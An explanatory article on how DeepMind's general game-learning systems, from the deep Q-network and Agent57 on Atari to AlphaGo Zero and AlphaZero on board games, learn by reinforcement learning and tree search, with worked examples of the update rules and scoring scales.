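# General game-learning systems: one method for board games and video games

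## What does it mean for one method to learn many games?

A general game-learning system is a computer program that learns to play many different games by a single method, with little or no engineering for any particular game. Three systems from the London company DeepMind show how the field developed. The deep Q-network (2013) learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen. AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by playing against itself. MuZero (2019) learned both kinds of game without being given the rules. Earlier champion programs worked differently. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on chess knowledge that people had programmed by hand, and it could play nothing else. The newer systems store their knowledge of a game in a neural network, as a very large collection of numbers set by training. The same method can therefore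 learn many games, but it is hard to say what a trained system knows.

### Learning from rewards

All three systems use reinforcement learning, which means they learn which actions to take by trial and error, using the rewards that follow. Breakout, one of the Atari games, is a simple example. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick broken. At any moment, the program is given a *state* (the positions of the ball, paddle and remaining bricks, and the ball's direction) and picks an *action*: left, right, or stay put. The game then moves to a new state, and the program receives a *reward*, the points scored in that instant.

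Chess fits the same scheme. The state is the position on the board, together with facts the board does not show, such as whether a king may still castle. The action is a legal move. The difference is that the reward is zero on every move but the last. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set the final reward to +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

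A program that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would play both games badly. Reinforcement learning aims instead at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here each r is the reward at a later step, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Any γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Schrittwieser and colleagues set γ to 1 for board games, where a win counts the same however long it takes, and to 0.997 for Atari games, which can run for up to half an hour. At 0.997, a point 230 steps from now counts about half as much as a point now.

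A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so it describes how the program plays. A *value* is the return that the program can expect from a given state. In chess, with γ at 1, the value is the expected result, so from a position worth +0.6 the program can expect to win 60 more games than it loses in every hundred. Programs need values because the latest reward is a poor guide to how good the current state is. A Breakout player may have just scored while the ball is already flying past the paddle. A chess player who gives up a queen loses no reward for doing so, and only the value of the new position shows whether the sacrifice was sound. Most of the difficulty of reinforcement learning comes from this delay between actions and rewards. A chess game of sixty moves ends in a single reward, which doesn't show which moves led to the result.

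### What training changes in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple fixed function. The weights are the network's *parameters*. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network, which takes in an encoding of the board and outputs a policy (a probability for every move) and a value (a single estimate of the result).

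Training changes only the network's parameters. The programmers' code, the number of layers, and the shape of the input and output stay the same. The parameters start out random, so the program plays randomly at first. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the program goes on to win, so the correct value was 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce this error, then shifts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over millions of positions. Nothing in this procedure is specific to chess, so in principle it can train the same kind of network to play another game.

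### Why board games and video games needed different methods

For decades, though, the two kinds of game belonged to separate lines of research. Programmers of board games know the rules and can give them to the program, which can then try out moves and the opponent's replies without playing them. Chess programs depended on this ability. Stockfish, the strong chess engine that Silver and colleagues used for comparison, examined about 70 million positions a second and scored them using human-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety.

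A program learning an Atari game is not given the rules, which exist only as code in the cartridge. Most research on these games uses the Arcade Learning Environment, or the Atari benchmark for short. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) and built it around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Sixty times a second, the program receives the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It can choose any of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the button pressed or not. Its reward is the change in the score. Learning is easier than in chess in that there is usually one player and points come often. But the rules are odd. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Atari's Pong, fully predicting where the paddle will go requires knowing the player's last 18 actions.

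Researchers therefore approached video games mostly with *model-free* learning, in which the program learns which actions work well without predicting what they will lead to. *Model-based* methods make such predictions, using either the game's actual rules or a network that has learned to imitate them. In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that model-free methods were still far behind the best programs in chess and Go, and that methods with a learned model were still far behind in Atari games.

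An experiment in the benchmark's first paper suggests that the main obstacle in video games was the lack of a model for predicting the results of actions, more than the joysticks and pixels. Bellemare and colleagues let two search programs use the emulator itself as a perfect model, by saving the game, trying some actions and restoring it. Exhaustive search was impractical, since looking one second ahead with 18 actions at 60 frames a second takes about 10⁷⁵ steps. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, did far better. In the game Zaxxon it scored 22,610, against 3,365 for the best learning program, and at least one of the two searches beat the learning programs on 49 of 55 games. Each decision took around 15 seconds, which was too slow for real-time play, but with a model available, search worked in most video games as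 it had in chess.

### Three senses of "general"

People who call a game-playing system general may mean quite different things by it:

- **A general algorithm.** The same learning procedure, with the same or nearly the same settings, starts from scratch on each game and produces a separate trained network for each.
- **A general network.** One trained network, with one set of parameters, plays many games.
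- **A general player.** The system plays a game it has never met before.

The deep Q-network, AlphaZero and MuZero are general algorithms. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of its three games. They used the same settings for all three, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves. The trained chess network could not make a move in shogi, because its output has 4,672 slots for chess moves and shogi needs 11,259. MuZero's settings vary somewhat more, with its search examining 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

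In its usual form, the Atari benchmark also measures general algorithms. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others, but the programs still practised each test game for 5,000 rounds before scoring began. Testing on separate games was still useful, because a method adjusted to a handful of games may be far less general than it looks. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest.

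None of this is evidence about the other two senses. An algorithm's ability to learn 57 games one at a time doesn't show whether a network that had already learned 56 of them would learn the last one more easily.

### Programs that read the rules

An older tradition, general game playing, aimed directly at building a general player. Its programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language and must then play it without human help. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to 1968, but its best-known argument comes from Pell's *METAGAME* (1992). Pell pointed out that when a chess program wins, the credit may belong to the programmer, who analysed the game and wrote the analysis into the program. He asked readers to imagine a researcher who will soon receive the rules of some game and must then, in a fixed time, write a program to play it for money. Experts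 on computer games could give this researcher the best chess program if the game was chess, he argued, but they had surprisingly little to offer if the game was new.

Pell's remedy was to have programs compete at games that their programmers had not seen. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) presents his own entry, Metagamer, which played a class of symmetric, chess-like games that includes chess, checkers and shogi. A second program generated new games in this class. Metagamer analysed the rules of each game, estimated the value of each piece, and passed the values to a standard search. It did not learn from experience, yet its piece values resembled those human experts use.

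An annual competition took the idea further from 2005 to 2016. Its organisers at Stanford University devised the Game Description Language, which describes a game as a set of logical statements defining the starting position, the legal moves, the effects of each move, and who has won. A player might get a minute or two with this description before the first move. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe the goal as playing a wide variety of games skilfully, given only the rules. AAAI (2010), the scientific society that hosted the contest, promised "previously unseen games", which makes this a test of general players in the strict sense. According to Miernik and colleagues, the logical inference the language required was so slow that large games became unplayable, and this was one reason the approach lost popularity.

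AlphaZero does not read a game's rules, as programs in this tradition do. Instead, people wrote a simulator for each game and designed the network's input and output by hand, as stacks of grids the size of the board. The chess input has 119 grids, which record the current and recent positions of each type of piece, along with castling rights and repetitions. The shogi input has 362 and the Go input has 17. The chess output has 56 grids for moves along rows, columns and diagonals, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen. A general game player in the Stanford competition needed no such help with a new game, so by that standard AlphaZero is less general.

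Pell's complaint, however, was about strategy, and AlphaZero addresses it rather well. The hand-made part encodes how the pieces move but not how to win. Its exact form also seems to matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grids for chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. AlphaZero learned its strategy through practice, playing 44 million games in the case of chess. In 1992 Pell had doubted that two beginner programs could teach each other chess, since neither would know enough to promote a pawn and so show the other what such a pawn is worth. AlphaZero overcame that obstacle, starting with random moves and playing only against itself.

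### Two yardsticks

To compare systems across games, researchers need a common scale. Raw Atari scores do not provide one, because one game may hand out points in ones and another in thousands. Bellemare and colleagues proposed to place each score within a range between two reference scores. Later work settled on random play as the bottom of the range and a human player as the top, which gives the *human-normalised score*:

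human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random) × 100%

A learning program, usually called an agent, can be scored on a scale where random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. In the 2012 results for the game H.E.R.O., random play averaged 712 points and a human beginner 6,087. An agent with 3,281 points therefore gets (3,281 − 712) / (6,087 − 712), or 48%, and one with 6,459 points gets 107%. The scale has no upper limit, and every percentage depends on who the reference human was. For a whole set of games, 57 in the usual version of the benchmark, researchers report the median or mean percentage. In this literature, *human-level* generally refers to some such comparison. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the deep Q-network was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the Atari games.

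Board games have no score to rescale, only wins, draws and losses against somebody. The usual measure is the *Elo rating*, a number for each player such that the difference between two players predicts their results against each other. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, and D is player A's rating minus player B's, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 10/11, so the stronger player should take about 91% of the points. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of the 10 used in chess, which would predict only 73% for a 400-point lead.) Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so some ratings have to be fixed to set the scale. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues fixed the ratings of established opponents at publicly available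 values and calculated AlphaZero's from games played at one second a move.

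## How did one design learn dozens of video games from the screen?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned Atari games by estimating how many points each joystick action would eventually bring and usually taking the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it with results on seven games. A fuller version in *Nature* in 2015 covered 49. By 2020 Agent57, a descendant of DQN, had passed the human reference score on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark.

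### From the screen to an action

DQN first shrinks each frame to a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four, because a single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, so the same weights respond to a ball wherever it appears. In 2013 the first layer had 16 grids, each 8 pixels square, and the second had 32 smaller ones. An ordinary layer of 256 units followed. The output layer estimates the value of each action the game allows, which meant between 4 and 18 estimates. DQN produces them all in a single pass, while some earlier designs had to run the network once for every action.

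Each output is an *action value*, written Q(s, a). It estimates the return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. To play, the program picks the action with the highest value. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, because it can't correct its estimate of an action it never tries. The probability of a random action is called ε (epsilon). Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1, which is entirely random play, to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there for the remaining nine million.

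### The Q-learning update

Nobody gives the network the correct action values. Q-learning, a method that is decades older than DQN, gets around this with a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available next. (If the game involves chance, this holds on average.) An untrained network breaks the condition almost everywhere, and training reduces the mismatch. For one step of play, the loss is

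L(θ) = ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. θ stands for the network's current parameters, and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The part before the minus sign is the *target*.

Suppose the program moves the paddle left in Breakout, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. In the next state, the network's highest estimate for any move is 2.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the network's estimate for moving left was 2.5, it was 0.48 below the target, and the loss is 0.48², or about 0.23. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to raise the estimate slightly towards 2.98. If the game had ended at that step, the target would have been the reward alone.

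About two thirds of this target (1.98 out of 2.98) is the network's own guess, and only the reward of 1 comes from the game. The method still works because the estimates gradually improve, first for the states just before a reward, then for the states before those. DQN never predicts the next screen, so it is a model-free method.

DQN's estimates give little weight to points far in the future. It picks an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a point five seconds away counts less than half as much as a point now.

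### Why training was unstable

Before 2013, researchers had good reasons to expect this to fail. They had shown that combining Q-learning with a neural network could make the estimates diverge, and most had turned to simpler linear functions. Mnih and colleagues describe two problems with the data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order learns much the same thing repeatedly. The policy also determines which data come next. If moving left currently has the highest estimate, most new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and this can feed back into the estimates.

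*Experience replay* addresses both problems. The program stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and keeps the latest million records. Each update uses 32 of them, drawn at random, so a batch mixes many moments of play and a record can be used in many updates. Q-learning can use even the many records that come from older versions of the policy, because it calculates its target from the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the program actually did next.

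Training can also go wrong because the target moves. In the Breakout example, the two successive states look almost the same, so a change that raises the estimate of 2.5 to 2.6 may also raise the next state's estimate from 2.0 to 2.1. The target then rises to about 3.08, and the error is still 0.48. The estimates can keep rising this way without getting closer to the true values. The 2015 version therefore calculated its targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that stays frozen for a set number of updates before a fresh copy replaces it. In the formula, θ⁻ stands for this copy's weights. While the copy is frozen, the target stays at 2.98 and the estimate can catch up.

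The team trained the system for 10 million frames with each combination of replay and the target network. In Breakout the full system scored 317 points. It scored 241 without the target network, 10 without replay, and 3 without either. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) write in *From Pixels to Actions*, their summary of the work for a general audience, that disabling replay caused "a severe deterioration in performance". The 2013 system also suggests that replay mattered more, since it had no target network and Mnih and colleagues still saw no divergence in any of their seven games. Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a commentary on the 2015 work, credits the target network with keeping training stable over 50 million frames and 49 games. That may be right, but the test runs were too short to show it.

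### Forty-nine games with the same settings

The network's structure, the learning procedure and all the settings stayed the same across the 49 games. The team had chosen the settings by an informal search on five of the games. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues had made one exception, using every third frame for Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers didn't show up in every fourth frame.

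The design still relied on some human knowledge. The team chose a convolutional network, which suits images, and decided that acting 15 times a second was enough. They gave the program the number of lives left and the number of actions available in each game, but not what those actions did. During training, they clipped the rewards so that any gain counted as +1 and any loss as −1. This let them use one learning rate for games with very different scoring, but it meant that the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

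For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, with the sound off. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It also passed 75% of the tester's normalised score, the team's threshold for human-level play, on 29 games. Later researchers questioned how good such human reference scores are. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) overstates DQN's results by crediting it with human-level play on all 49 games.

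DQN's results varied enormously from game to game. Papernotes lists 401.2 points in Breakout against the tester's 31.8, and human-normalised scores of 1,708% in Boxing, 2.5% in Private Eye and zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and broke them from the back. Kumaran and Hassabis call this surprisingly far-sighted, though DQN did not have to work out future moves to do it. The network's estimate of the position's value rose from about 17 to above 23 as the ball broke through, so the agent could find the tunnel by choosing actions with higher estimated values.

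In the 2013 tests, DQN scored 1,705 in Seaquest, a submarine game, while the expert human scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed results like this to the difficulty of games that need a long-term strategy.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated random exploration

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of ladders, ropes and traps. To score its first points, the player must reach a key, which takes a long run of well-chosen actions. But in Breakout, even a player acting at random breaks a brick now and then, so the network has points to learn from almost at once.

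As a simplified calculation, suppose the key is 100 decisions away and half of the available actions at each decision are good enough. A random player would then reach the key about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Until it does, every reward is zero and every target is zero plus a discounted guess, so the estimates contain no information about which way to go. DQN's occasional random actions do not help much, since they are single departures from a policy that is itself arbitrary. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, describe this as the main limitation of exploring with ε, which rarely finds a course of action that extends far into the future.

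*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) noted that no published method had learned anything in some Atari games, and proposed starting training from positions saved during human play. This helped with the hardest games, but the agent was no longer learning from the screen and score alone.

### Rainbow combined six repairs

Meanwhile other researchers were fixing DQN's learning rule one fault at a time. Hessel and colleagues put six of these repairs into a single agent, which they named Rainbow:

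- *Double Q-learning* corrects a bias towards high estimates. If two actions are each worth 2.0 and the network rates them 1.8 and 2.2, the maximum puts 2.2 into the target. Double Q-learning picks the action with the main network but takes its value from the target network.
- *Prioritised replay* draws records with large errors more often than the rest.
- *Multi-step learning* adds up the real rewards of several decisions (three, in Rainbow) before it falls back on an estimate.
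- *Distributional learning* predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns, where DQN predicts only the average.
- *Duelling networks* estimate separately how good the state is and how much better or worse each action is than the average one.
- *Noisy networks* replace ε with random noise in the weights, which the network can learn to ignore in familiar situations.

With the same settings for all 57 games, Rainbow reached a median human-normalised score of 223%, against 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. When the researchers started the games from positions in human play, Rainbow's median fell to 153%. They interpreted the gap as a sign of how much an agent had overfitted to its usual way of playing.

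They also removed the six parts one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning caused the largest drops, and the full agent beat both reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning or the duelling network made little difference to the median. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, concludes from Rainbow that different improvements fix different faults and often complement each other. The double Q-learning result complicates this a little. Rainbow's 51 possible returns ran only from −10 to +10, and the true returns were often higher, so the agent was already underestimating them. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit cancelled the upward bias that double Q-learning was meant to correct.

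### From R2D2 to Agent57

R2D2, which Kapturowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, ran many copies of a game at once and stored all their experience in a single replay store. Its network was recurrent, so it carried a hidden state from one step to the next and could retain information from more than the last four frames. R2D2 scored above the human reference on 52 of the 57 games. On the other five, it often learned almost nothing, as did other leading agents of the time.

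*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) traces these failures to two problems. One is exploration, as in Montezuma's Revenge. The other is working out which early action caused a late reward, as in Skiing. The player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the only reward comes at the end. An agent that misses the second gate gets no feedback about it until the finish.

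For exploration, Agent57 took over a bonus from Never Give Up, an earlier agent by much of the same team. Besides the points from the game, the agent receives an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

internal reward = novelty within this game × (long-term novelty, held between 1 and 5)

The program calculates novelty within a game by comparing the current observation with a memory of what it has seen since the game began. This novelty fades quickly, so staying in one room soon stops earning a reward. A separate network measures long-term novelty, which fades slowly over the whole of training. The program multiplies the two to get an internal reward. If the novelty within the game is 0.5 and the long-term factor is 3, the internal reward is 1.5, even though the score has not changed. This gives the agent a reason to keep going towards the key before it has ever scored.

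The bonus can also get in the way. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, each with its own weight β (beta) on the bonus and its own discount factor:

total reward = game reward + β × internal reward

A policy with β at zero maximizes only points, while policies with a large β explore and have shorter horizons. Never Give Up used one network to estimate the values for all of these mixtures. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed the weakness of this in a toy game, an empty room with a coin that earns 1 point and ends the game when picked up. To earn points, a policy should go straight to the coin, but to find novelty it should avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the researchers increased the bonus, the single network became worse at fetching the coin. Agent57 uses two networks, one for game rewards and one for the bonus, and adds their outputs. In Surround, a game with a similar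 conflict, this change raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the best possible.

Agent57 also learns which of the 32 policies to use, by treating the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying machines out and playing the best one so far. Before each game, the program favours policies with a high average score or few trials over the last 160 games. Half of the time, it chooses at random instead. The averages include only the game's real score, so exploration that never leads to points doesn't raise a policy's average. The program ignores older results because the policies keep changing as the network learns.

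The choices differed sensibly between games. In Skiing, the program soon settled on a very high discount factor. In Gravitar and several other games, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that gave more weight to distant rewards and to points. The highest discount factor available was 0.9999, at which a reward nearly eight minutes away still counts for half its value. R2D2 with that setting also passed the human reference in Skiing, but became very unstable when the researchers used the setting for every game. A variant of R2D2 that used the bandit method to choose its discount factor passed the human reference in 54 games.

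Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared the agents in several ways. The last column of the table caps each game's score at 100%, so very high scores in some games cannot offset poor scores in others.

| Agent | Games above the human reference | Median score | Average with each game capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 52 | 1,936% | 94.3% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 1,360% | 95.1% |
| MuZero | 51 | 2,382% | 89.9% |
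| Agent57 | 57 | 1,933% | 100% |

Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human reference on all 57 games, although MuZero's typical scores were higher. Agent57's figure for each game is the highest average score that its six runs reached at any one point in training.

Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. It passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. Later work greatly reduced the practice needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for a successor called MEME, which averaged about 41,000 points in the game Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 3,100 after a billion. With 90 billion frames, though, Agent57 reached about 253,000, three times MEME's score after a billion.

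### Why this seemed too weak for chess and Go

Learning values by trial and error had succeeded in a board game long before DQN. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by self-play with a small neural network and reached a superhuman level. According to Mnih and colleagues, attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The dice lead games into varied positions, so the program explores without a separate mechanism for it. They also make the values smooth, which means a small change to the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly.

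Chess has neither advantage. Moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one, and a network that evaluates positions without searching has to get every such case right. A program that searches can correct a poor estimate by trying the move and finding the reply that refutes it. Mistakes also do less harm in most Atari games, where a paddle that starts in the wrong direction can often turn back a fraction of a second later. DQN's success at video games therefore did little to change the view that chess and Go needed look-ahead, though a much later system, QZero, learned Go by Q-learning. The first programs to master these games with neural networks kept the search and used learned values to guide it.

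## How did one algorithm learn chess, shogi and Go by playing itself?

AlphaZero learned by training a neural network on the results of its own tree search. The network proposes moves and estimates the result of the game. The search uses both outputs to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and training then adjusts the network to predict them. The next search starts from better proposals, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind developed this method in stages, removing some human knowledge from its Go program each time.

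### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Deep Blue scored chess positions by combining more than 8,000 factors, as Nielsen notes in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016). Nobody found a comparable formula for Go, where strong players explain their judgements in vague terms such as "good shape". From 2006, Go programs got around part of this problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games to the end from a position and counts the wins. The programs reached a strong amateur level and stayed there for years.

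AlphaGo replaced much of this guesswork with two neural networks. The policy network learned to predict human moves from about 150,000 games by good players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, it played like a decent amateur. The value network learned to predict the winner of games the policy network played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo's tree search used the policy network to decide which moves to examine. It judged the resulting positions with the value network and by quickly playing the game out from there to the end. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play*, experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

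AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started it from random play and gave it one network with policy and value outputs. They also removed AlphaGo's quick games and the hand-designed features it had received along with the stones on the board. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

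The team also trained an identical network on human games to see whether they would have helped. This network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did (54% correct against 49%) and played better at first. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so predicting expert moves well was a poor guide to playing strength.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so the program turned every position into eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward and castling differs on the two sides of the board. AlphaZero therefore doesn't use symmetry, even in Go. It predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, since chess and shogi games can end in draws. DeepMind had also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on Go, a step it dropped for AlphaZero.

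AlphaZero's training procedure was also simpler than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far, and a newer network replaced that network only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game test. AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually, and always generates games with the latest version.

### The knowledge that remained

AlphaZero was still given the exact rules of each game. Its search used them to work out the position after each move it considered, to detect the end of a game and to score the result. It could therefore look 20 moves ahead without any error in where the pieces would stand. The network assigned some probability to illegal moves, so the program used the rules to set those probabilities to zero and then rescaled the rest. MuZero later replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model.

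Apart from the hand-designed input and output, the human contributions were small. For example, Silver and colleagues capped the length of games and counted a chess or shogi game that reached the cap as a draw. The cap was 512 moves for chess and shogi and 722 for Go, according to settings that appear in *Alphazero news*, a TalkChess forum discussion in which a member of the project took part.

AlphaZero had no table of piece values, library of openings or stored endgames. A conventional engine can have all three, including endgame tables that list the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces.

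### How the search chooses a move

The search starts from the current position and builds a tree whose branches are moves leading to new positions. For each move, the program stores the probability the network gave it (P), how many times the search has visited it (n) and the average value of the positions reached through it (Q). One pass through the tree is a *simulation*, and during training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move it played.

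A simulation begins with *selection*. At each position the program follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have worked well. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the search visits a move and grows slowly as it visits other moves.

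Suppose a position has three moves and N = 9, so √N = 3. With c at 1.25, the scores are:

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 3 / 7 = 0.32 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 3 / 4 = 0.28 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 × 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.38 | 0.38 |

The search explores B next. The network rated A twice as highly, but B has done slightly better so far and has half as many visits. C has no average yet, so its Q starts at 0, as in AlphaGo Zero.

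After B, the program applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, then to its own replies, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds this position to the tree, a step called *expansion*. The network evaluates the position once, and the program stores the resulting probabilities as the P of each move available there.

The search then passes the network's value for the new position back up the path, a step called *backup*. It adds one visit to each move on the path and includes the new value in that move's average. The value changes sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the new position is worth 0.35 to the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average falls from 0.55 to (3 × 0.55 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.50. B's score drops to 0.74 and A's rises to 0.84, so the next simulation follows A.

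If A and B both kept an average of 0.50, C's bonus would grow until the search first visited C, after about 30 visits in all. If that visit found a strong position, C's average would jump and more visits would follow. A low rating from the network therefore delays the search of a move but doesn't rule the move out.

In the AlphaZero settings on TalkChess, c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, which makes long searches a little broader. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows how the preferred move can change during a search. In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually chose a different pawn move, in a search of up to a million simulations.

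### Averages and best replies

Stockfish and nearly every other strong chess program of the time used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes that each player will choose the best available reply and skips any branch that provably can't affect the decision. It gives a position the value of the single line of play that results from best moves on both sides. AlphaZero instead evaluates a move by averaging the values of all the positions it has visited after that move.

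Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks, whose estimates are good overall but sometimes badly wrong. If a search compares 100 positions that are all worth 0, and the network mistakenly rates one of them 0.8, the maximum is 0.8 but the average is 0.008. However, averaging also means that one strong reply by the opponent hardly changes the result at first. The selection rule corrects this by making the search visit that reply more and more often.

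The team did not test this hypothesis separately. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search, so averaging could not have been enough without a good network. AlphaZero did gain more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo, the leading shogi program, even though it examined far fewer positions.

### How search results become training targets

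Every position in a game of self-play produces one training example. It contains the position, the share of visits that the search gave to each move (written π) and the final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p and its value v to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared error of the value. The second part, summed over all moves a, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's visit shares. The last part discourages large parameters θ. Its constant c is much smaller than the one in the selection rule.

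Suppose the 800 simulations in the example end with 240 visits to A, 540 to B and 20 to C. The visit shares are 0.30, 0.675 and 0.025, while the network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second part of the loss is then 1.02, and it would fall to 0.72 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network had valued the position at 0.5 and the player went on to win, the first part adds (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of B, lowers those of A and C, and raises the value. In a similar position later, the search will try B first and can use its 800 simulations to check B more deeply.

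Each round can improve on the last because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. In a tournament by Silver and colleagues, the trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, at five seconds a move. Without search, the same network played the move it gave the highest probability and was rated 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo. Training on visit shares builds some of the search's advantage into the network, and the next search adds to it. The results of the games also keep correcting the values the search depends on.

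The first games are random, but they still end, and the rules determine the true result. As in DQN, the network's estimates improve first for positions near the end of the game and then for earlier ones. Search helps because, from a slightly earlier position, it can reach positions that the network already evaluates accurately.

Like DQN, AlphaZero must explore moves that it currently rates poorly. In the example, a move with a probability of 0.001 would have a bonus of only 0.035 after 800 visits to other moves, so the search would never try it. During training, AlphaZero therefore replaces a quarter of each probability at the top of the tree with random noise. If the noise for this move is 0.1, its probability becomes about 0.026 and its bonus would reach 0.91, so the search is very likely to try it. AlphaZero also chooses some of its moves in proportion to their visits, instead of always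 playing the most-visited move, which makes the games more varied.

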